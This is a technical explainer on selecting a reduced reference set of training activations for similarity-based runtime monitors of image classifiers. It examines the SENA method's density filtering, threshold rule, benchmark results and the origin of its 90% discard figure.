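# Choosing a small reference set of training activations for similarity-based runtime monitoring

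## What does a similarity-based monitor compare, and why shrink its reference set?

A runtime monitor checks a trained neural network's predictions while the network is in use and rejects those that the rest of the system should not rely on. This is needed because a classifier returns an answer for every input, often with high confidence, even when nothing in its training is relevant to that input. For each new input, a similarity-based monitor takes the values that the network computed internally, measures how far they are from values recorded on the training data, and rejects the prediction if the distance is too large. The stored training values form the monitor's reference set (some papers call it a memory bank). The monitor's builder has to choose which values to store, and the default of storing all of them takes a lot of memory and computation.

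The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) sorts monitors by how they attach to the network. Internal mechanisms alter the network so that it returns an estimate of trust along with each prediction. External mechanisms are separate components that read the network's inputs, hidden layers or outputs. A similarity-based monitor is external and reads a hidden layer, so a safety team can add one to a finished network without retraining it. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, similarly distinguishes the input, the output and the "situation representation" inside the model, and only the last still lacks an established kind of monitor.

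### One image through the monitor

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training. A network trained on it transforms the pixels of an image, such as a photograph of a truck, layer by layer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) uses a network whose second-to-last layer produces 512 numbers, which the final layer turns into ten class scores. An activation vector is the list of values that one layer produces for one input. The monitor copies the 512-number vector, h, while the network goes on to predict "truck".

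Before deployment, the builders run the training images through the same network and store their activation vectors. At runtime, the monitor computes a score from the distances between h and the stored vectors. Sun and colleagues scale every vector to length 1 and use the Euclidean distance from h to its k-th nearest stored vector, with k = 50 on CIFAR-10. *SENA* (Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, 2023), which the next section examines, instead averages the distances from h to all the stored vectors of the predicted class. Both monitors accept the prediction if the score is at most a threshold α and reject it otherwise. Sun and colleagues typically set α so that about 95% of normal data passes, which requires no examples of abnormal inputs.

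The choice of layer determines what the distances mean and much of the computation they require. Most similarity-based monitors read the penultimate layer, the one just before the class scores. Early layers represent the raw detail of an image and later ones its interpretation, and the class scores depend on the penultimate values alone. In the SENA paper, Ferreira and colleagues call this layer the most informative one and cite Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling's *Outside the Box* (2019), but the experiment there supports a weaker claim. It monitored the last three hidden layers of a network for handwritten digits, singly and together, with some digits withheld from training to serve as unknowns. The penultimate layer was precise enough by itself when the network had been trained on many of the digits, but no single layer matched the combination when it had been trained on few.

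Later results don't settle which layer is best to monitor. In *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025), switching from the final layer to a single intermediate one brought at best small and inconsistent gains. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) found the final layer suboptimal on medical images. Both studies scored confidence rather than distance. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that a nearest-neighbour detector, which does use distance, improved when it used intermediate layers as well as the final one. It also reports that the most useful layer for its own detector varied by dataset. The 2025 survey finds no agreed guidance on which layer to monitor. The penultimate layer remains in favour partly because it is compact. Intermediate activations can exceed a million values per input,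 as *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) points out, and distance methods work less well at that size.

SENA also keeps a separate reference set and threshold for each class, and the network's prediction selects which pair to use. If the network predicts "truck", the monitor compares h with truck vectors only, so a vector that lies among the ship vectors still counts as distant. Classes whose vectors scatter widely can have looser thresholds, and a builder can leave out any class that the network never gets wrong. Sun and colleagues instead pool all classes in one set. With ten classes of equal size, separate sets cut the comparisons per input to a tenth, but memory use stays the same because any of the ten sets may be needed next. The saving in comparisons also depends on how the monitor is programmed. Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026),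 in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, computed the distances to every stored vector before discarding the other classes, and their per-class version ran no faster than the pooled one.

### Wrong predictions and unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can reject a correct prediction (a false alarm) or accept a wrong one (a miss). False alarms make the system less available, and misses make it less safe. Changing α reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

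*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard that trade is at present. It tests monitors on a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network erred on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. A monitor that read the network's internal features, checking ranges of values rather than distances, caught errors on 4.0% of all images, missed them on 16.2%, and raised false alarms on 6.6%. It therefore rejected more good predictions than bad ones, and the paper concludes that availability remains too low for safety-critical deployment.

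Both definitions take the correctness of the prediction as the yardstick. A large part of the literature uses another one, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which asks whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is only a proxy. They define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs on which it is right,

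D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the true answer, and they give the name out-of-model-scope detection to the task of rejecting everything outside D_f. The scope changes whenever the network changes. Whether an input is out-of-distribution depends on the task and the training data alone.

A monitor that detects out-of-distribution (OOD) images perfectly can still miss the network's errors and reject its correct predictions. In an example from Guérin and colleagues, a network correctly classified 93.7% of the original CIFAR-10 test images and 80.4% of the same images with the brightness factor set to 2. The definition of OOD doesn't settle whether the brightened images count, but if they do, a perfect OOD detector rejects all of them, and about four in five of those rejections are false alarms. The same detector accepts every original image, including the 6.3% that the network gets wrong.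 Guérin and colleagues simulated such a detector for 27 OOD datasets and two network designs. Even in the most favourable group, where the OOD images belonged to classes that the network had never learned, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases.

Dario and colleagues therefore reserve the OOD label for monitors that use only the input or data about it. They classify any monitor that uses the network's hidden layers or outputs as an out-of-model-scope monitor, because an unusual activation vector may come from an unusual input or from the network processing an ordinary input incorrectly, and the vector alone isn't enough to tell which. Sun and colleagues presented and tested their nearest-neighbour method as an OOD detector, but under this scheme it is an out-of-model-scope monitor. OOD monitors can still catch errors. In the heaviest simulated fog, the runway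 network erred on 29.3% of images, and a monitor based on simple image statistics such as brightness caught nearly all of those errors, but it also rejected about 94% of the correct predictions. The feature-based monitor raised far fewer false alarms in the same fog but missed most of the errors.

The monitor's purpose determines which activation vectors belong in its reference set. The network that Guérin and colleagues used misclassifies 127 of its 50,000 training images. The vectors for those images belong in the set if the monitor is meant to recognise the training distribution, but not if it is meant to catch errors, because they would mark as safe a region where the network has already failed. Leaving such vectors out raised the average share of errors caught by a simple monitor from 0.75 to 0.77 over 54 tests, with average precision unchanged to two decimals. This small gain shows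 that a subset can work better than the full set.

### What it costs to keep everything

Suppose the training data yields n activation vectors of d numbers each. At the usual 4 bytes per number they take up 4nd bytes. To compare an input with one stored vector s, the monitor can expand the squared distance as

‖h − s‖² = ‖h‖² − 2 h·s + ‖s‖².

The last term does not depend on the input, so the builder can compute it in advance. The monitor computes ‖h‖² only once per input. It must also compute the product h·s, which takes d multiplications per reference activation, or about nd for the whole set.

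ImageNet, the standard large image collection, has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, and ResNet-50, a widely used network, has a penultimate layer of 2,048 values. Storing everything then takes about 10.5 GB, and each input needs 2.6 billion multiplications. A forward pass through ResNet-50 itself takes roughly 4 billion, so an exhaustive comparison comes near the cost of the prediction that it checks. The same arithmetic gives very different bills for other settings:

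| Training data and layer | Vectors × values | Memory | Multiplications per input | Memory if 10% of vectors are kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, penultimate layer | 50,000 × 512 | 102 MB | 26 million | 10 MB |
| ImageNet, compact embedding | 1.28 million × 384 | 2.0 GB | 0.5 billion | 0.2 GB |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 penultimate layer | 1.28 million × 2,048 | 10.5 GB | 2.6 billion | 1.05 GB |
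| ImageNet, intermediate layer with a million values | 1.28 million × 1,000,000 | 5.1 TB | 1.3 trillion | 0.5 TB |

How much this storage matters depends on the method, the hardware and the size of the network. *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data* (2025), which classifies images by looking up stored examples, needs about 2 GiB for ImageNet at 384 numbers per image. It notes that a 1,000 GiB disk costs around $100 and calls storage almost negligible compared with the costs of training and inference. That is fair for a server with a compact embedding, but less persuasive when the monitor shares a small onboard computer with the network or the method needs more than the bare vectors. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025), for example, reports 8 GB for embeddings of 768 numbers, because its density statistics take up about as much space again. The relative overhead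 is also largest for small networks. In Lindner and colleagues' work, which uses such distances to undo rotations and other distortions before classification, adding the nearest-neighbour store increased the size of a digit classifier from 18.7 MB to 229.7 MB and the computation per batch of 128 images from 27.8 to 45.3 billion operations. With larger networks the relative increase in running time can be slight, and search indexes can avoid many of the comparisons.

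### The selection problem

Write S for the full set of n training activation vectors and R for the subset that the monitor keeps. The retained share is ρ = |R| / |S|, and both memory and exhaustive comparison fall in proportion to it. Let q(h, R) be the monitor's score for an activation vector h, and let m_R(h) equal 1 (reject) when q(h, R) > α_R and 0 (accept) otherwise. The problem is then to choose R, with at most ρn members, so as to minimise

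Pr[ m_R(h) ≠ m_S(h) ],

the probability that the small set and the full set lead to different decisions on an input met in operation. A low value carries a guarantee of a kind. If the two monitors disagree on a fraction ε of inputs, their overall rates of wrong decisions, false alarms and misses together, differ by at most ε, because one can be right and the other wrong only where they disagree.

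The threshold has the subscript R because it has to change with the reference set. Removing stored vectors either increases the distance to the k-th nearest one or leaves it the same, so a monitor that kept its old k and threshold would raise more false alarms, even on the same inputs.

A harder obstacle is that nobody can evaluate this probability when building the monitor, because it concerns inputs that have not arrived yet. Every selection rule therefore optimises a substitute computed from the training data. Agreement with S is also a doubtful goal if S contains vectors that should not be there, as the 127 misclassified images suggest. SENA proposes a smaller set partly because selection is expected to filter out outliers as well as save memory.

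There are five ways to shrink the reference set. SENA keeps a dense core, the vectors in the regions where its estimate of the training density is highest, on the assumption that these best represent the rest. A coverage rule chooses vectors so that no training vector lies far from a stored one, which protects rare modes, the small separate groups of valid activations that a dense core may drop. Random sampling needs no density estimate or distance calculation, and on average it reproduces the proportions of the full set. Distribution matching searches for a subset whose overall statistics resemble those of S more closely than a random draw of the same size would. The fifth option replaces stored samples with a summary computed from them, such as a mean and covariance for each class or the range of values that each neuron took.

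## How does SENA weight and filter training activations?

SENA stands for Similarity-Based Error-Checking of Neural Activations. It builds a monitor for each class in four steps, using the training images labeled with that class. Ferreira and colleagues use only training data because nobody knows in advance which abnormal inputs the network will receive in operation.

The SENA paper uses "true positive" and "false negative" in two senses. In the building steps, a true positive is a training image that the network classifies correctly. In the experiments, it is a wrong prediction that the monitor rejects. Calling the training images "correctly classified" and "misclassified" helps avoid confusion.

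### Building the monitor for one class

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of trucks. The builder first runs all of them through the trained network and records the penultimate-layer activation vector of each. The vectors of trucks that the network classifies correctly go into a set called S_ok, and those of misclassified trucks go into S_err. S_err is usually tiny. The network that Guérin and colleagues used made 127 errors on 50,000 training images, so each class's S_err would hold about 13 vectors on average.

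The second step is the selection itself, which the authors call core support extraction. It starts by weighting every vector in S_ok with a kernel density estimate (KDE), an estimate of how densely the data lie around a point. The method places a smooth bump on every vector and averages the bumps. With Gaussian bumps, the weight of a vector s is

w(s) = 1 / (m b^d (2π)^(d/2)) · Σ_j exp(−‖s − s_j‖² / 2b²),

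where m is the number of vectors in S_ok, d the number of values in each, and b the bandwidth, which sets the width of the bumps. A vector with many close neighbours lies under many overlapping bumps and gets a high weight. The factor in front of the sum is the same for every vector, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

The builder then keeps the k vectors with the highest weights and discards the rest. Ferreira and colleagues set k to "10% of the training set". They presumably mean 10% of the class, or about 500 trucks, because with ten equal classes, 10% of the whole set would be enough to keep every truck. The builder doesn't filter S_err, which is too small to need it.

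SENA uses a KDE rather than a mixture of Gaussians because a KDE requires no assumption about the form of the distribution. A grid search sets the bandwidth by trying a list of candidate widths and keeping the one with the best score. The paper doesn't specify the list or the score, although the bandwidth can change which vectors count as densest, especially when each has hundreds of values. The paper justifies Gaussian bumps with a plot in which the distances between correctly classified and misclassified vectors look Gaussian. This is a weak reason, because the KDE smooths the correctly classified vectors themselves, and the shape of a set of distances is a poor guide to the bump that suits them.

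The third step computes two sets of Euclidean distances. D_in contains the distances between all pairs of kept vectors, and D_err contains the distances from each kept vector to each misclassified one. With 500 kept trucks and 13 misclassified ones, D_in has 124,750 distances and D_err has 6,500. In the fourth step, the builder collects every distance from either set that falls in the range where the two sets overlap, from the smallest distance in D_err to the largest in D_in. The threshold α is the mean of the collected distances plus one standard deviation.

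If the network makes no errors on a class, D_err is empty and α is the largest distance in D_in. In a possible third case, every misclassified vector lies farther from the kept vectors than any two kept vectors lie from each other. The overlap is then empty and has no mean, and the paper gives no rule for this case.

At runtime, SENA rejects a prediction if the average distance from the new activation vector to the kept vectors of the predicted class exceeds α. The whole procedure is short:

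```
BUILD, for class c
  S_ok  = activation vectors of training images labelled c, predicted c
  S_err = activation vectors of training images labelled c, predicted otherwise

  b = bandwidth found by grid search on S_ok
  for each s in S_ok:
      w(s) = Gaussian KDE of S_ok with bandwidth b, evaluated at s
  R = the 10% of S_ok with the largest w(s)

  D_in = Euclidean distances between all pairs in R
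  if S_err is empty:
      alpha = max(D_in)
  else:
      D_err   = Euclidean distances from each r in R to each e in S_err
      overlap = members of D_in and D_err
                greater than min(D_err) and smaller than max(D_in)
      alpha   = mean(overlap) + standard_deviation(overlap)
  store R and alpha for class c

CHECK, for a new image
  c = class that the network predicts
  h = penultimate-layer activation vector
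  reject if the mean Euclidean distance from h to R of class c
  exceeds alpha of class c; otherwise accept
```

Neither S_err nor the discarded 90% of S_ok is needed after building.

### Which errors set the threshold?

*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) used misclassified inputs as well as correctly classified ones before SENA did, although Ferreira and colleagues describe using both as unique to SENA. The earlier monitor checks activations against stored ranges of values. It uses patterns from misclassified inputs to produce a third verdict, "uncertainty", between acceptance and rejection, whereas SENA uses misclassified samples only to place the threshold.

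SENA also uses an odd selection of errors to set each threshold. If the network mistakes a training image of a truck for a ship, the image's vector enters S_err for the truck class and helps set the truck threshold. But when the network makes the same mistake in operation, SENA consults the ship monitor. The truck monitor only has to catch ships, cats and unknown objects that the network calls trucks, and no such vectors went into its threshold. SENA excludes other classes by design, and the stated reason is that the true class is unknown at runtime. But the builder does have training images of other classes that the network calls trucks, and these are closer to the errors the truck monitor has to catch.

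### Ten samples through the filter

This example uses a class with ten correctly classified samples, a single value in each activation vector, and a bandwidth of 3. Each weight below is the sum of the bumps at that sample, without the constant factor. The builder keeps the four samples with the highest weights, because keeping a tenth would leave only one.

| Activation value | 10 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 18 | 22 | 40 | 41 | 43 | 70 |
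|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2.02 | 3.27 | 3.67 | 3.62 | 3.10 | 1.62 | 2.55 | 2.75 | 2.41 | 1.00 |
| Kept | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |

The sample at 41 gets 1 from its own bump, 0.95 from its neighbour at 40 and 0.80 from the one at 43, for a total of 2.75. The isolated sample at 70 has only its own bump, and SENA's filter is meant to discard outliers like this. But the filter also discards all three samples around 40, a compact group that makes up 30% of the class, because all four places go to the larger group. Ranking by density doesn't allot places in proportion to group size, so a group can lose all its members while a denser one keeps more than its share.

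Each of the densest samples is typical, but together they don't necessarily represent the whole class, and in the example they clearly don't. Ferreira and colleagues, however, say that the densest samples best represent the original distribution.

Now suppose the network misclassified two more samples of the class, at 20 and 30. The distances between the kept samples are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 5. The distances from the kept samples to the misclassified ones are 2, 4, 5, 7, 12, 14, 15 and 17. The two sets of distances overlap from 2 to 5, and the distances strictly inside that range are 3, 3 and 4. Their mean is 3.33 and their standard deviation is 0.47, so α = 3.80.

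A new input at 17 lies 2.0 from the kept samples on average, and the monitor accepts it. An input at 20, where the network erred in training, has an average distance of 4.5, and the monitor rejects it. The monitor also rejects an input at 41, which has an average distance of 25.5, although the network correctly classified all three training samples in that area. Of the ten correctly classified samples used to build it, the monitor would reject six. Without the two misclassified samples, α would be 5, and the monitor would accept the input at 20 but still reject the same six.

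The example is exaggerated because it has one dimension and two well-separated groups. Whether real classes lose groups this way depends on how their activation vectors are distributed. The SENA paper does not report how many activations the filter removed.

### The 38 tests

Ferreira and colleagues tested SENA on three image classification datasets: CIFAR-10 (small photographs), SVHN (house numbers) and MNIST (handwritten digits). They used ResNet models from earlier work by Kimin Lee and colleagues for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and a small network of their own for MNIST. They tested the ResNets on new classes, transformed images and adversarial attacks, and the MNIST network only on new classes.

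Sixteen tests use new classes. A network trained on CIFAR-10 receives, for example, traffic signs, fractals or house numbers, and the MNIST network receives letters, clothes, hand signs or characters from *The Simpsons*. The network can't classify any of these images correctly because their true classes aren't among its options. Another sixteen tests transform ordinary CIFAR-10 and SVHN test images by blurring, pixelating, shuffling pixels, rotating by 25 degrees, or changing brightness, contrast, opacity or saturation. The strength was set so that each network became unreliable without being reduced to guessing. The last six tests apply three adversarial attacks, which change an image to make the network fail. FGSM takes one step in the direction that increases the error, PGD takes several smaller steps, and DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction.

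The four rival monitors work as follows:

- Outside-the-box, the method of Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, groups the training vectors of a class into clusters. For each cluster it records the lowest and highest value of every neuron, which defines a box, and it rejects a vector that falls outside all the boxes of the predicted class.
- Maximum softmax rejects a prediction if the probability that the network assigns to its chosen class is too low.
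- Maximum logit does the same with the raw class score, before conversion into a probability.
- Energy combines all the raw scores into one number, the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials.

Only the first reads activations as SENA does. The other three measure the network's own confidence.

The main score is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for chance. If E is the number of errors that the monitor catches, C the number of correct predictions that it accepts, F the false alarms and M the misses, then

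MCC = (E·C − F·M) / √((E + F)(E + M)(C + F)(C + M)).

MCC penalises a monitor that does well only by always accepting or always rejecting, but it also depends on how common errors are. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, measured 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 using ResNet weights from the same work by Lee and colleagues. Suppose that a monitor catches 90% of such a network's errors and raises false alarms on 10% of its correct predictions. On 10,000 ordinary test images mixed with 10,000 images of new classes, the monitor's MCC is 0.80. On the ordinary images alone, with the same two rates, it is 0.59. MCC values are therefore easier to compare between monitors within one test than between tests. Ferreira and colleagues caution, in discussing the attacks, that results depend on how much OOD data a monitor receives.

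These ten tests show the range of the results:

| Test | Outside-the-box | Max softmax | Max logit | Energy | SENA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, new classes from CIFAR-100 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10, new classes from SVHN | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| SVHN, new classes from CIFAR-10 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| MNIST, letters | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
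| CIFAR-10, blur | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, shuffled pixels | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| SVHN, contrast | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| SVHN, rotation | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD attack | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| SVHN, FGSM attack | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

SENA and outside-the-box do equally well on new classes. Each wins eight of the sixteen tests and averages 0.73, while the confidence scores average 0.44 to 0.49. Both also miss far fewer errors than the other three methods, and differ significantly from them on a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two methods across paired results. But the sixteen results come from only three trained networks, so they are less independent than the test assumes.

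Transformations are harder for SENA, and its average falls to 0.44, against 0.51 for outside-the-box. It has the best score in four tests and the worst in five. Both activation monitors raise what the authors call a "huge amount" of false alarms, while the confidence scores raise few. A likely reason is that a transformation moves the activation vector away from the training data even when the network still classifies the image correctly. This can't happen with new classes, because the network gets every image from a new class wrong.

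SENA's shortfall comes entirely from SVHN, where it averages 0.42 and outside-the-box averages 0.57. On the eight CIFAR-10 transformations, SENA averages 0.46 and outside-the-box 0.45. A reference set that keeps only the dense core might well have trouble with house numbers whose contrast or angle has changed, but so might a score based on average distance. The results can't separate these two possible causes.

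SENA missed the fewest errors on adversarial attacks, and its average MCC is 0.52, against 0.46 for outside-the-box. This lead in MCC depends on one test, the PGD attack on CIFAR-10, where SENA scored 0.68 and no other monitor exceeded 0.21. Over the other five tests, outside-the-box is slightly ahead, 0.51 to 0.49. SENA did best on all three CIFAR-10 attacks, but outside-the-box beat it on all three SVHN attacks. In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues recommend dedicated monitors for adversarial inputs because these inputs are likely to fool general monitors. The SENA paper presents its attack results only as a possible guide for later work.

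The paper also ranks the five monitors in each test, with 1 as the best, and reports their average ranks. Several of these averages don't match the MCC values in the same tables. If tied monitors share the mean of their places, the five ranks in each test add up to 15, so the average ranks must too, but the reported averages for transformations add up to 13.1. In the attack tests, SENA came first three times and second three times, which gives an average of 1.5 under any treatment of ties, but the paper reports 1.2.

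| Monitor | New classes, printed / recomputed | Transformations, printed / recomputed | Attacks, printed / recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside-the-box | 1.5 / 1.5 | 1.6 / 2.0 | 1.5 / 1.75 |
| SENA | 1.5 / 1.6 | 2.5 / 3.0 | 1.2 / 1.5 |
| Energy | 3.2 / 3.7 | 2.6 / 3.0 | 3.3 / 3.3 |
| Max logit | 3.7 / 4.1 | 2.6 / 3.0 | 4.0 / 4.1 |
| Max softmax | 4.0 / 4.2 | 3.8 / 4.0 | 4.3 / 4.3 |

The corrections don't change the main conclusions, but SENA no longer ranks second under transformations, where it is level with energy and maximum logit. This agrees with the paper's statistical test, in which outside-the-box performed best and the others performed similarly.

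SENA beats outside-the-box in 16 of the 38 tests and loses in the other 22. It also needs much more memory. With 512 neurons and three boxes per class, the number of boxes that Dang and colleagues used, outside-the-box stores 3,072 numbers per class. SENA's 500 vectors take 256,000, about 83 times as many. However, SENA doesn't require choosing a number of clusters.

The gap between these two and the confidence scores is harder to interpret because the three confidence monitors needed thresholds. Ferreira and colleagues gave each the threshold with the best MCC on the training images. They call this challenging but realistic, and it keeps test data out of the tuning. But a network is almost always right on its own training images, and usually very confident, so there are few errors to tune on and the threshold may work poorly on new images. Dang and colleagues tuned thresholds on held-out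 images instead and still had trouble when errors were rare or very common. With the F1 score as the target, 116 of their 864 thresholds rejected every image in the evaluation set. Some of SENA's advantage over the confidence scores may therefore come from how their thresholds were chosen.

### Why a tenth?

Ferreira and colleagues give two reasons for keeping 10%. Earlier work had found that selection by density can discard up to 90% of a dataset without a drastic loss of performance. They also expected a larger k to do no harm, since it would give SENA more information about the distribution. They say they did not test other values for lack of space.

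The second reason conflicts with the paper's claim that the filter removes samples that make correct and wrong predictions harder to tell apart. If that claim is right, raising k must at some point let those samples back in and make the monitor worse. If raising k is always harmless, filtering saves memory but does not improve accuracy.

The filter may also be unable to remove the intended outliers. In the SENA paper's conclusions, these are misclassified samples whose vectors resemble those of correctly classified samples, sometimes more closely than the correctly classified vectors resemble each other. Those outliers are in S_err, but the filter works only on S_ok. It can remove a correctly classified truck that lies far from other trucks, but misclassified trucks that lie among the others all stay in S_err and influence the threshold.

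Three further runs would have shown what the selection contributes, each with the threshold computed afresh for the new set:

- SENA with all of S_ok, to measure what discarding 90% costs or gains.
- SENA with a random tenth of S_ok, to measure what the density weighting adds to a plain reduction in size.
- SENA with other shares, such as 1%, 5% and 50%, to show whether 10% is a sensible setting or just one that worked.

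The paper includes none of these controls. Its finding that a monitor doesn't need all the training data holds in a limited sense, since SENA matched outside-the-box on new classes with a tenth of the data. But that comparison changes the score and the threshold as well as the stored data, so it can't show that the densest tenth is better than any other tenth. The most important control is a random tenth. SENA scores an input by its average distance to the set, and the average over 500 randomly chosen vectors should be close to the average over all 5,000, so a random tenth may well match the densest one.

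SENA's published code lets others do these runs. Guérin and Guiochet, who co-wrote the SENA paper, later worked with Dang and colleagues on the threshold study, which covered 24 combinations of dataset, network and monitor but did not include SENA. Its monitors were outside-the-box, maximum softmax, energy and one based on the Mahalanobis distance, a distance to class averages that allows for how the data spread.

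SENA's test images also include little of what Ferreira and colleagues call semantic shift, in which an object of a known class appears with unusual attributes or in an unusual setting. Their survey gives the examples of an overturned truck and of pedestrians in winter clothes seen by a detector trained on summer images. It distinguishes such cases from corruptions of familiar scenes, such as blur or fog. Nearly all of SENA's sixteen transformations are corruptions, and the closest to semantic shift is a rotation by 25 degrees. If the training data contain a few overturned trucks that the network classifies correctly, their vectors are likely candidates for removal by a density filter, and the monitor may then reject the next overturned truck, an error that none of the 38 tests measures.

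The paper does not test the choice of k, so the support for 10% comes from the earlier work, which studied classifiers for data that change over time when the true labels are not available.

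## Where does the claim that 90% of samples can be discarded come from?

SENA's procedure for choosing samples first appeared in *AMANDA*, a 2018 master's thesis by the SENA paper's lead author, Ferreira, which was followed by a journal paper in 2019. The thesis presents a classifier for data that change over time. The classifier weights samples with a KDE, keeps the densest ones and retrains on them. The thesis attributes part of the classifier's speed to removing up to 90% of the training samples "in some datasets". The classifier has good reasons to discard samples, but those reasons mostly don't apply when the network and the training set are fixed.

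### Streams whose labels never arrive

One of Ferreira's datasets records four people typing the same password 400 times each. A security system could recognise them by their typing rhythm, but people type faster with practice, so their timings drift away from those the classifier learned. In operation, the system isn't given the typist's true identity. Researchers use the term extreme verification latency for this situation, where only a small initial portion of the data, usually 5%, comes with true labels.

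A classifier can label each new batch using labelled samples from earlier data, then use some of those samples, with its own labels, to help label the next batch. Core support extraction is a way of choosing which samples to pass on. Dyer, Capo and Polikar (2014) argue in *COMPOSE* for passing on samples from the centre of each class, because the centre overlaps most with the region that the class will occupy next, whether the class moves, rotates, expands or contracts.

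COMPOSE finds the centre geometrically:

1. It connects the samples of a class into a mesh of triangles, or of their higher-dimensional equivalents if the data have more than two features.
2. It removes every triangle whose circumscribed circle has a radius above a set limit. What remains is an alpha-shape, an outline that can have holes and separate pieces.
3. It peels triangles from the edge, one layer at a time, until it has removed the chosen share of the samples.
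4. It passes the remaining samples on with their labels.

Dyer and colleagues removed 60% to 70% of the samples in their main experiments and found that accuracy depended heavily on the percentage removed. They suggest that removing too many loses samples needed for the next batch, while removing too few leaves samples that overlap with another class and mislead the classifier.

Peeling an outline is different from ranking by density, but it can drop the same samples. In the SENA example, which has ten values, the triangles become line segments between neighbouring values. With a limit of 5, the outline has one piece from 10 to 22 and another from 40 to 43, and it leaves out the isolated sample at 70. Peeling one layer leaves 13, 15, 16 and 18, the same four samples that the density ranking kept. The group around 40 disappears because it is too small to have an interior.

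The computation needed to find the outline grows steeply with the number of features. Dyer and colleagues give an upper bound on the computation needed to build the mesh from n samples with d features. The bound grows as n to the power ⌊(d + 1)/2⌋. With eight weather measurements per day, each yearly batch took 20 to 30 minutes. With 512 features, the exponent would be 256.

Capo, Sanchez and Polikar therefore tried a Gaussian mixture in *Core support extraction for learning from initially labeled nonstationary environments using COMPOSE* (2014). A Gaussian mixture describes a class as a sum of bell-shaped clusters. According to Ferreira, this version fits mixtures of 1 to 20 clusters to each class, picks one using a criterion that penalises extra clusters, and keeps the samples closest to a cluster's centre. Capo and colleagues found the outlines more versatile in most situations, but the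 mixture let COMPOSE handle many more features without affecting its accuracy.

### How AMANDA filters a batch

AMANDA replaces the outline or mixture with a kernel density estimate. After labelling a new batch, it pools the batch with the samples it kept earlier, estimates the density at each sample, and keeps the share of each class with the highest density.

There are two versions. In the first, the user fixes the cutting percentage, the share of samples to discard, for the whole stream. The second recalculates it for every batch as

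a = max(0.5, min(0.9, √2 − H)),

where H is the average Hellinger distance between the earlier samples and the new batch, taken over the features. The Hellinger distance compares two histograms and is 0 if they are identical. By this formula, AMANDA discards the maximum of 90% unless H exceeds about 0.51. The reasoning is that two similar batches contain much the same information, so little of their combined data needs to stay.

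The limits of 50% and 90% come from problems Ferreira had in the experiments. If every batch has n samples and AMANDA discards a share a of the pool each time, the number kept settles at n(1 − a)/a. Discarding 50% therefore keeps n samples, and discarding less keeps more, including many old ones. Discarding 90% keeps only n/9. Ferreira warns that above 90% the classifier may overfit to the few samples left, and that it struggles when classes are unequal in size or one class surrounds another.

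The largest cut Ferreira explored was 90%, and the thesis doesn't identify it as the best setting.

### What did the tests show?

Ferreira used 17 synthetic and 3 real datasets, each with 2 to 10 features. Most of the synthetic ones have only two features and consist of simple shapes that move around a plane. The real ones are the typing data, daily weather records and electricity prices.

Ferreira first compared ways of estimating density. The Gaussian mixture did best on nine synthetic datasets, and the KDE on five synthetic datasets and one real one. Two versions of DBSCAN, a method that finds clusters by counting neighbours within a radius, did best on four and three synthetic datasets. These add up to more than 17, presumably because of ties. Although the mixture did best more often, Ferreira chose the KDE because it assumes no particular shape and doesn't require choosing a number of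 clusters. In a plot of one class surrounding another, the samples that the KDE kept also spread further than the mixture's elliptical selection. Ferreira didn't compare any of these methods with a random selection of the same size, a control that the SENA paper also lacks.

The typing data is the only data for which the thesis reports accuracy at different percentages of samples discarded. It gives these results for two classifiers: nearest neighbours, which takes a vote among the closest stored samples, and label propagation, which spreads labels from sample to sample.

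| Share discarded | Nearest neighbours | Label propagation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85.39% | 72.04% |
| 60% | 87.17% | 71.38% |
| 70% | 87.76% | 87.23% |
| 80% | 90.13% | 88.68% |
| 90% | 89.14% | 88.29% |

Accuracy rose as the share of discarded samples increased from 50% to 80%, then fell by less than a point at 90%. With batches of about 200 samples, the formula above gives roughly 50 stored samples in total for the four typists at 80%, and 22 at 90%. But the dataset has only 1,600 samples, and the table starts at 50% discarded, so it doesn't show the accuracy with all samples kept.

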